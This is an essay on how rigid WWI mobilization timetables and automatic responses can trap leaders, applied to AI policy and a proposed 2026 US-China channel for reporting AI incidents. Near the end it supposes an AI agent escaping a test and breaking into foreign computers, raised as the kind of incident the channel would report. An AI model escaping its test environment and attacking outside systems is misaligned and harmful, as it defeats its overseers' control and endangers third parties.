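By 1914 the armies of Europe had planned their first moves in great detail. A single German army corps needed 280 trains, according to HistoryNet. HuffPost's *The lamps are going out all over Europe* says the trains ran exactly twenty minutes apart and that mobilization suspended the civilian timetable. At that spacing, one corps would occupy a railway line for nearly four days. Sending it somewhere else meant rescheduling everything behind it.

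The British historian A. J. P. Taylor argued in *War by Timetable* that these plans made war unavoidable once a crisis set them off, because they depended on railways. The expectation of a short war made delay look even more dangerous. Van Evera (1984) described how Europeans increasingly believed that attackers would win quickly, although machine guns and barbed wire were making defence stronger. A general who expects attackers to win quickly will want to move first and will resist giving diplomats another day.

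The events at the end of July partly support Taylor. Russia ordered general mobilization on 30 July, and Germany declared war on it two days later. Germany's plan required an attack on the Belgian city of Liège within days, so mobilizing left almost no time for talks. On the evening of 1 August, Kaiser Wilhelm II mistakenly thought Britain might stay out of the war and keep France out too, so he asked to send the whole army east against Russia. His chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, told him this was impossible. The staff had stopped updating its plan for a main attack in the east the year before.

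In *The Marne, 1914*, which the blog post *El labrador y la serpiente* (2020) reproduces in part, Holger Herwig rejects Taylor's explanation. He writes that no government mentioned an unstoppable military timetable when it decided on war. Civilian leaders weighed their chances and chose to fight, and the deployment plans became central only afterwards. In *The Illusion of Limited War*, Jarausch (1969) similarly describes a deliberate gamble by the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg. The chancellor backed an Austrian war against Serbia and accepted the risk of a wider one. He hoped to split Russia, France and Britain, but the gamble failed when Russia mobilized.

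Historians still disagree about how to divide the blame. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare list six views of who caused the war, some treating it as inadvertent and others as deliberate. A 2017 H-Diplo/ISSF forum discusses the argument that Fritz Fischer, who blamed Germany, and others underestimated how much the Germans were reacting to Russian moves.

Herwig is probably right that the timetables did not force anyone to choose war. Tsar Nicholas II called off general mobilization on 29 July, after a telegram from Wilhelm, before approving it again the next day. But the plans help explain why leaders who had taken a risk found it hard to back out. They could start a large war quickly but had no well-prepared plan for a smaller response. A government with only one reply ready for an AI breakthrough, such as sweeping sanctions, could get into a similar position.

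Automatic replies also remove the person who might notice a mistake. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged this to be a false alarm and told his superiors so. An official who declines to act is a weakness in the sample trigger, but was a safeguard in this case because nobody can withdraw a nuclear strike.

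Even a harmless reply can waste money if it comes before the confirming test. In March 1989 two chemists in Utah announced that they had produced nuclear fusion at room temperature. Fifteen days later the state's legislature voted $5 million for the work. Other laboratories could not reliably reproduce the result. Langan Riekhof and Lin write that the main lesson of cold fusion was that it is dangerous to bypass other scientists' checks.

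So a trigger can reasonably start tests, repairs and warnings without waiting for a leader. A leader should still decide on anything that would hurt the rival or invite retaliation. Washington and Beijing seem to accept a version of this for military force. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that, according to the treasury secretary, the two presidents agreed at the Shenzhen summit in November that no major military operation should begin without human involvement.

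### Asking Beijing

A government that is unsure about an alarm could also ask the other side. On 20 September 2026 Bessent said that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky's *Bessent* (2026)). He made the proposal in talks with the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng. The proposal left out chip export controls (Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026)). China's commerce ministry called the AI part of those talks the first dialogue on the subject under the two countries' trade consultations (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)).

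The presidents endorsed the idea within a week. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a regular AI dialogue, with the next exchange in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. But in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to report.

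Progress since then has been slow, at least in public. On 11 November Bessent said the channel would carry prompt notices of serious incidents involving either country's models, but he gave no start date (EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026)). He also said the governments planned to share good practice in testing models before release. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found six days later that no public document named the channel's staff, its threshold or what should happen after an alert. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

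The channel would help more with alarms about incidents than with alarms about secret breakthroughs. Its stated purpose is to let a government report trouble with its own models, such as an agent that escapes from a test and breaks into foreign computers. A prompt notice could stop the other side from mistaking the break-in for an attack, the danger Christopher LaRoche raised in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, as EconoTimes reports. That purpose does not cover a secret breakthrough, and neither government has promised to disclose one.

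American officials would also learn little from a denial alone. Suppose they think a cyber attack is equally likely to have been a deliberate Chinese operation or an accident. If Beijing would deny a deliberate attack 95 per cent of the time and deny intent after an accident 99 per cent of the time, a denial lowers the probability of a deliberate attack only from 50 to 49 per cent. Suppose Beijing also sends computer records that it would share after 60 per cent of accidents but could convincingly fake after only 10 per cent of deliberate attacks. The probability then falls to about 14 per cent. The channel would therefore be more useful if the two sides agreed beforehand on what evidence to send. EconoTimes also reports Kyle Chan's view that cooperation might start with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, and his warning that distrust could hinder progress.

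Earlier crisis lines have a mixed record. During the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, President Lyndon Johnson told Moscow over the hotline that American aircraft were flying to help a damaged American ship, which removed one possible cause of alarm. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.
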